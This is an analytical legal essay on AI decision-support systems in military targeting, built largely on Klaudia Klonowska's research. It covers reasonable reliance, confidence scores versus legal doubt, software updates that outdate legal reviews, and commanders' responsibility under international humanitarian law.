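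The second case is the FSPRT, a French watchlist of people suspected of radicalisation, which held more than 20,000 names in 2018. Algorithms contribute to it, but so do relatives, teachers and the police. Anwar and Klonowska collected warning signs from public statements, including growing a beard, disliking dogs and suddenly sleeping on the floor. The authorities also match the list against records of psychiatric patients. This case extends the argument beyond engineers, since a worried parent can also help to make someone a suspect.

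Anwar and Klonowska, working from leaked slides, press reports and court papers, describe Skynet as feeding a kill list. But when the journalist Ahmad Zaidan sued over his suspected place on that list, an American court found that he had not adequately shown a link between the list and Skynet. The slides show how analysts identified suspects, but not whom the United States killed as a result.

Lavender seems to carry a similar risk. A shared WhatsApp group may connect two fighters, but it may equally connect a fighter to a cousin or neighbour. Lawyers can use the article to ask which facts about a person any such system counts, and whether those facts would show that the person is a fighter if an analyst presented them without a score.

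### Do humans or machines perform better?

In a book chapter, which the Asser Institute's *[New publication] Rhetoric and regulation* (2025) summarises, Klonowska and Taylor Woodcock criticise the common defence of military AI that people make terrible mistakes too, so the question should be whether machines make fewer. They argue that this comparison treats humans and AI as rivals for the same job, when in practice people work with the software and the work changes. Measures of speed and accuracy can also create false expectations about how a system will perform in war.

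Stories of Purpose's *AI in the battlefield* uses drones to illustrate the point in an AI-generated summary of the chapter. Drones removed the pilot from the cockpit, but they also changed how armies watch and choose targets and created new jobs for people. Klonowska and Woodcock themselves add that even a system that performs well can have "unintended consequences" because of how people interact with it.

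Software with a lower error rate than human analysts can still make more mistakes if it produces many more targets. Kohavi's figures are 50 targets a year for the analysts and 100 a day for the software. If, purely for illustration, the analysts got 20 per cent of targets wrong and the software 10 per cent, the analysts would make 10 mistakes a year and the software 10 a day. The software would therefore put far more civilians in danger unless someone caught its errors.

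A system's average performance also doesn't settle whether a particular strike is lawful, because the rules on precautions and proportionality apply to each attack separately. A commander who ignores clear signs that a family is inside a building cannot justify striking it by showing that the software is usually right.

The best case for comparing machines with humans starts with human failings. Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer who defends autonomous weapons, argues that combat with machines will eventually be more humane than combat with human soldiers. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), he answers critics who consider this too optimistic. Soldiers get tired, frightened and angry, and they misread what they see. Critics who count only the errors of machines may defend a method that kills more civilians.

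The law gives this argument some support. The duty of precaution covers the choice of means and methods, so an army with two ways of identifying a target must compare them. If one reliably spares more civilians and is available, the law may well require the army to use it.

The soldier who criticised the phone formula made this kind of comparison, saying that without the software the army might have telephoned residents to see who was at home, which would have been slower but more accurate. Klonowska and Woodcock are right that "humans or machines?" is too crude a question. It becomes useful when applied to two complete procedures for the same task, including the people involved and the number of targets each produces. The answer is then evidence about which precautions were feasible, but the commander still has to justify the particular attack.

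Some critics, such as Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) in *Programmed to Obey*, oppose autonomous weapons even on the assumption that the weapons follow the rules on the conduct of hostilities better than people do. Their argument is normative and would not make a careful system unlawful under existing rules.

### Human judgement, companies and the commander's responsibility

Governments often promise to keep human judgement in military AI. In the Asser Institute's *[Interview] Klaudia Klonowska* (2025), Klonowska doubts that their spending matches the promise. A state that buys AI to speed up its operations is unlikely to add checks that slow them down. She says states are instead running "trust calibration" projects, which aim to stop users from rejecting the software.

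"Calibration" should mean that officers both accept good recommendations and reject bad ones. Klonowska uses the word in this fuller sense in a March 2026 interview with the University of Amsterdam, where she says it is very difficult to get operators to step in exactly when a system fails. To tell whether an army is aiming for calibration or only for greater use, one could check whether it measures how often its staff catch planted errors or only how often they use the system.

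In the 2026 interview, Klonowska also notes that IHL applies to states and does not directly require companies to follow its principles, although their design choices affect whether soldiers can comply. This matters less for the Gospel and Lavender because Unit 8200 considered hiring a firm such as Palantir but decided to build its own software, and Israel is responsible for the conduct of its own military engineers. When a company builds the system, the state has to secure the same information and control through a contract.

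Klonowska gives the example of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI model Claude, over the use of Claude in targeting operations. She concludes that companies can influence military practice through how they design their products, but that AI companies had lacked clarity about how the government would use their systems and what limits it would set. She was describing the situation in March 2026, which may have changed since.

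One could object that the law already puts responsibility in the right place. Additional Protocol I addresses its main precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A commander knows the military situation and can refuse to strike or ask for more evidence, whereas an engineer who labelled data two years earlier knows nothing about the house being targeted. If the law spread responsibility across everyone who worked on the software, each could blame someone else.

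This is a good reason not to treat engineers as if they had ordered the attack, and Klonowska does not propose to reduce commanders' duties. She goes a little too far in saying that international law currently leaves engineers unaccounted for. States are responsible for what engineers in their armed forces do, and anyone who knowingly helps to commit a war crime can be prosecuted. Careless work without criminal intent is harder to deal with, but Mimran and his co-authors point out that accountability for battlefield mistakes is virtually nonexistent with or without AI.

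The objection is weaker where the commander could not have known about the problem. Suppose the engineers know that the training data labelled rescuers as fighters, and the commander hears only that the system is 90 per cent accurate. The commander might act reasonably on that information and kill a rescuer. The reasonable commander standard would excuse the commander, and little in the law would apply to the engineers.

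An army can close much of that gap while keeping the commander responsible. It can require engineers to record how they chose the labels and what the tests measured, have a lawyer approve the definition of a target before training begins, and tell commanders the system's known weaknesses along with its accuracy figure. A commander who had been told of those weaknesses and ignored them would find it much harder to argue that a strike was reasonable.

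## Reasonableness, doubt and reliance when AI systems keep changing

Armed forces and their suppliers keep changing targeting software after they field it, so a warning about a system's weaknesses helps a commander only while it still describes the system in use. Klonowska's doctoral thesis, *Techno-Legal Tinkering in War*, examines how those changes affect the law.

The University of Amsterdam has embargoed the full text of Klonowska's thesis until 18 March 2028. Until then, the public can follow its argument only through a summary, table of contents, list of interviews and bibliography, along with her blog posts and press interviews. These contain her conclusions but little of the evidence behind them.

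### How Klonowska studied the question

Klonowska combines legal analysis with science and technology studies, a field that examines how technical and social choices shape each other. She interviewed sixteen people, including seven Americans, seven Dutch participants and two people at NATO bodies. Among them were the head of the law department at West Point, the Dutch army officer who served as envoy to Task Force 59, and a scientist at the Dutch research organisation TNO who has published on confidence scores.

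Nobody on the list is identified as an engineer at a software company, which is a gap in a thesis about what engineers do. Klonowska partly fills it with company material, including a blog post about the working day of a Palantir engineer stationed with customers. Such posts show what the engineers do, but a company is unlikely to publicize updates that went wrong.

### How tinkering works

Klonowska traces tinkering to the difficulty of matching training data to a real battlefield. Suppose a program learned to find military aircraft by training on satellite pictures of uncovered aircraft. In 2023 Russia began covering some of its aircraft with car tyres, possibly to protect them against Ukrainian drones, according to a CNN report in Klonowska's bibliography. The program might then miss aircraft it would have found a month earlier.

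Engineers near the front then collect new pictures, label them, retrain the model and send the new version to the units. It finds aircraft under tyres, but it may also start to mark scrapyards. With enough time, the army could first run it on thousands of pictures, but in a war the units want it that night. Klonowska told the University of Amsterdam that armed forces usually cannot test updated systems adequately, and that a small change in the code can have big consequences. Discovering a targeting system's mistakes also takes time in war, and when they are found, the engineers change the program again.

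Freezing the program would not solve this, because it would keep missing the aircraft covered with tyres. Klonowska accepts that tinkering is necessary, but she worries that the promise of the next improvement makes today's flaws look temporary, so people get used to working with them.

Klonowska concludes that tinkering changes what commanders consider reasonable in attack decisions, which is the "legal" part of techno-legal tinkering. Under the reasonable commander standard, if most commanders rely on software that nobody has tested since its last update, doing so may start to look reasonable.

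That is a plausible account of military expectations. The claim that the law itself has changed is harder to support, because a court can find a widespread habit unreasonable. The published parts of the thesis cite no judgment in which such habits changed the legal standard.

### When a legal review goes out of date

Tinkering can also make an Article 36 review out of date. Suppose a ministry approves version 1 of a program in January because it wrongly marks only 2 in every 100 civilian vehicles as military. By June the engineers have changed it nine times, and version 10 wrongly marks 8 in every 100. The approval is still in force, but it is based on the error rate of a version that no unit uses any more.

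This conclusion is an inference from Klonowska's account. Her published work comes close to it but does not state it. In *Designing for Reasonableness* (2024), a Lieber Institute blog post, she writes that the accuracy figures a legal review may use come from controlled tests and are a poor guide to how a system performs once it evolves with battlefield data. Her forthcoming article on feedback loops and Article 36 reviews may state the conclusion, since its title refers to "offline learning" systems, which change only when engineers retrain them.

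Other writers already treat this as a distinct problem. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists updates and retraining among the ways a fielded system can diverge from the one lawyers reviewed. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* warns that the pace of front-line innovation seen in Ukraine strains American policy on weapons reviews. Kwik's *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (2025) proposes repeated reviews instead of a single one.

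Sending every update through a full review would delay urgent repairs. An army could instead run each new version on a fixed set of test pictures, and have lawyers review it if it marks more civilian objects than before or if someone gives it a new task. That would have caught version 10, but it would not catch mistakes about things missing from the test pictures, such as the scrapyards.

### Why engineers cannot program reasonableness objectively

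Some researchers hope to build the legal standard into the software. Klonowska argues that this cannot produce an objective answer, because developers make subjective choices when they select data and design a model.

The law does not define "reasonable" precisely enough to program, so engineers would need examples. They might ask people which strikes seem reasonable and train a model on the answers. Klonowska devotes part of a chapter to such public surveys and to the "illusion" of common sense.

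One difficulty is deciding whom engineers should ask about reasonableness. In *Designing for Reasonableness*, Klonowska recalls a dispute between legal scholars. Blank, Corn and Jensen held that judging an attack requires solid experience of military operations. Dill replied that weighing military gain against human life draws on basic moral commitments and is not a technical military judgement. Engineers take a side in this dispute when they choose whether to survey the public or only officers.

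Averaging people's answers does not remove their disagreement. Suppose 100 people consider a strike that would destroy a rocket launcher and probably kill four civilians, and 55 call it reasonable. A program trained to follow the majority would approve the strike, and the commander might never learn that 45 people objected. The answers would also be a poor guide if the launcher had run out of rockets.

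Armed forces already use numbers such as the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher-level approval. A strike below the cut-off is not automatically lawful, but busy staff may come to treat it as if it were. HCSS's policy note *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025) warns that the speed and scale of AI-DSS could worsen the risks of relying on numbers.

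Besides warning against automated legal judgement, Klonowska's blog post treats reasonableness as the product of a whole arrangement that includes software, analysts, procedures and orders. Lawyers usually connect it with the commander's experience and character. But a computer vision program may process thousands of photographs and show analysts only the few that it labels "military missile vehicle". The commander then judges the situation from a selection the program has already made.

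This raises a hard question about what information was "available at the time". Suppose the database holds a photograph of children playing beside the vehicle, but the program never displays it. Klonowska counts everything the algorithm had access to as available. A commander could fairly reply that nobody can weigh a photograph they have not seen. Much should depend on whether a routine search would have found it. If so, the failure to search counts against the commander or the staff.

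Klonowska suggests that software offering several courses of action may encourage reflection, while a single recommendation discourages it. That is sensible, but three options based on the same mislabelled photograph would share its mistake. The options should also include not attacking.

### Task Force 59 and the single dashboard

Task Force 59 is Klonowska's main example of how software narrows what a commander sees. The unit experiments with unmanned vessels and AI in the Middle East. CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* describes the unit's purpose as speeding up the use of data- and AI-driven technology. One of its exercises, Digital Horizon, brought together 15 unmanned systems for three weeks in late 2022.

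Suppliers promise commanders a "single pane of glass", one screen that combines all the incoming data into a common picture. Klonowska argues that the screen hides how many separate systems and private companies lie behind it. Her examples include BigBear.ai's Ursa Minor dashboard and a computer vision program that the task force used.

An empty patch of sea on such a dashboard may mean that no ships are there. It may also mean that a drone has gone back to recharge, that a detection program missed a small wooden boat, or that a filter removed the boat because it looked unimportant. The commander sees the same blank patch in each case, and finding out which explanation is right could mean questioning several companies, each of which knows only its own part of the system.

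Klonowska therefore doubts that anyone can simply "open the black box" of a dashboard made of many connected systems. She concludes that dashboards affect what commanders think about as well as what they see, since people rarely investigate something that never appears. Task Force 59's experiments dealt largely with watching the sea, so they are better evidence about attention than about attacks. A paper map also leaves things out, but its users can usually see how old it is. A dashboard could similarly mark areas that no sensor has covered recently.

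### Why a confidence score is not legal doubt

A confidence score is an AI system's numerical estimate of how likely one of its outputs is to be correct. A program might label one vehicle "tank, 0.97" and another "tank, 0.61", and the lower score should prompt the user to check the second vehicle more carefully.

Klonowska found that armed forces struggle to introduce and interpret these scores, which often frustrate users. She titles one section "Just Tell Me if it's Right". Some forces have experimented with setting a threshold in advance so that users reject the system less often. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, the screen might show the first vehicle as a tank, without a score, and leave out the second. The user no longer has to interpret a number, but someone else has decided how much doubt is acceptable, perhaps months earlier and for every target.

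Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and has a similar rule for objects normally used by civilians, such as houses and schools. It does not define doubt as a percentage. In Cakmak's *[Interview] Klaudia Klonowska* (2025), Klonowska explains that confidence in international law might mean near-certainty that a target is lawful, whereas a confidence score estimates whether an object is, say, a tank. Correctly identifying a tank does not show whether its crew is surrendering.

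A supplier can truthfully call a detector 90 per cent accurate even when most of the objects it flags as military are civilian. In an example that is not Klonowska's, an area contains 50 military objects and 950 civilian ones. A detector that is right 90 per cent of the time on each kind flags 45 of the military objects and 95 of the civilian ones. Only 45 of its 140 flags, or about 32 per cent, are correct.

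The 32 per cent is an overall rate for all the flags, not the score on any one of them, and some of the 140 may deserve far more confidence than others. Engineers can check the scores by counting how many of the outputs that scored about 0.9 were correct. If nine in ten were, the scores are well calibrated, at least under the conditions of that test.

Suppose the test used 500 military and 500 civilian objects. The same detector would have produced 450 correct flags and 50 false ones, so 90 per cent of its flags would have been correct. In the area with only 50 military objects, that share falls to 32 per cent, although the detector has not changed. Scores that fitted the test would be much too high there unless the engineers adjusted them.

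Klonowska therefore holds that nobody can infer a commander's degree of doubt, or the lawfulness of an attack, from a score without understanding the system in its context of use. In the conference abstract *Knowing with algorithms* (2024), Klonowska adds that testing procedures and accuracy rates themselves help to produce a sense of certainty. That sense is not always false. A test on recent pictures of the same area could usefully show the commander that two in three flags are wrong.

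### What reasonable reliance asks of a commander

Klonowska's proposal is "reasonable reliance". Commanders must judge whether depending on an AI system is reasonable in the specific situation, and she regards managing the system's uncertainties as part of their job. The published summary contains no checklist, but her posts and interviews suggest questions such as these:

- **Did the developers design the system for this task?** She told the University of Amsterdam that armed forces apply many AI tools to tasks for which nobody specifically designed them.
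- **Does it work in today's conditions?** Her example is a program that fails to identify targets properly in the rain.
- **What has changed since the last test?** In the interview with Cakmak, she warns that new data, weapons and enemy tactics can make past performance a poor guide.
- **What other evidence supports the output?** Without another source, an analyst may be unable to verify a target.

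Whether it is reasonable to rely on a system can change within a day. A commander might reasonably rely on a ship detector to find warships in a harbour on a clear morning, but not to distinguish armed boats from fishing boats in a storm that afternoon.

According to the thesis, such questioning is difficult for several reasons. Operations move quickly, and there are fewer "legal breaks", presumably pauses in which lawyers can give advice. Explanations of an output also have limits. For example, a saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced the program, but the output can be wrong even when those are the right parts. Users may also trust a system too much or too little.

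Klonowska also discusses "legal disincentives" to reject AI outputs, under the heading "Honest Mistakes?". Her concern is probably that a commander who acts on an AI system's mistaken flag can plead an honest mistake, while one who overrides a correct flag has to explain why the enemy escaped. If reliance had to be reasonable, the first commander would also have to explain the decision.

Her table of measures to support reasonable reliance is still under embargo. In public, she has recommended examining how a system categorises targets, designing interfaces that encourage reflection and giving people enough time to review recommendations. She also wants lawyers involved when developers choose a model, because an interpretable model may suit some tasks better than a slightly more accurate one that people cannot interpret.

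### Can AI improve verification?

Klonowska accepts that AI can sometimes help with compliance, for example when software that analyses the indirect effects of an attack broadens an assessment of proportionality.

The worked example shows how software could help verify targets. Suppose a second detector, also right 90 per cent of the time on both military and civilian objects, checks the 140 flags. It would keep about 40 of the 45 military objects and about 10 of the 95 civilian ones, so roughly 81 per cent of the remaining flags would be correct. This works only if the two detectors make different mistakes. A second detector trained on the same mislabelled pictures would confirm many of the false flags.

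Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that these precautions should begin before the human operator is involved. An army can reduce false positives when it decides which groups or objects are lawful targets, chooses how to classify them and selects the features the software will use, and again when the software classifies and locates a particular target. This is better than leaving the duty mainly to the commander, who cannot fix badly chosen features during a battle. It also lets the commander ask a more practical question, whether anyone took these precautions.

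The evidence of benefits is stronger for speed than for civilian protection. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, report that with the Maven Smart System, 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003. This comparison does not show how many targets were correct. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early American experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. Civilian harm increased when the military introduced AI, but this does not prove that the software caused the increase.

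Speed also makes reasonable reliance harder. Critics told a hearing in Washington in September 2026 that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Checking the 140 flags at ten minutes each would take one person more than 23 hours.

A commander could learn a lot sooner by having someone check 20 randomly chosen flags. That would take under three and a half hours, and on average only six or seven would prove correct. The commander would then have good reason to stop relying on flags alone. Checking the sample would not verify the other 120 objects, and each attack would still need its own check.

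How much haste the law should excuse depends partly on whether the enemy forces the army to act quickly or the army chooses to. Few checks may be feasible when a rocket launcher is about to fire, but if the target is a warehouse that will still be there next week, the army has usually set its own deadline. Klonowska points out that the duty to take feasible precautions means little in practice if an army operates too fast to take them. An army that buys software to find more targets should therefore not cite the resulting workload as its reason for checking less.

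### What may have changed since 2024

Klonowska's interviews ended in August 2024, so their evidence of slow integration, awkward dashboards and frustrated users comes from an early stage. In March 2026 she still told the University of Amsterdam that "these systems are not advanced; the aspirations are".

According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, Admiral Brad Cooper wrote that same month that advanced AI tools could do in seconds work that once took hours or days. Cooper had commanded US naval forces in the Middle East during Task Force 59's early experiments. A Lawfare article describes battlefield AI as "in a full sprint". Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* says advanced militaries already use AI of this kind in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

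Her remark now seems too broad as a description of the technology. Her finding that integration is slow also needs to be tied to the time she made it, although armed forces can adopt a system quickly and still spend years repairing it. Large language models may make some of her detailed findings less relevant. A model that drafts a plan of attack produces many connected claims, and a single confidence score would be little help in judging them. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* treats decision support built on the most advanced models as a distinct policy problem and calls for procurement standards on reliability and monitoring.

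Error rates would still matter with better models. If the detector in the worked example correctly classified 99 per cent of both military and civilian objects, it would flag about 50 military objects and 10 civilian ones. About 84 per cent of its flags would then be correct, up from 32 per cent, but roughly one in six would still point to a civilian object. The argument about tinkering also holds for better models as long as suppliers keep replacing them, because a commander still needs to know whether anyone has tested the version now in use.
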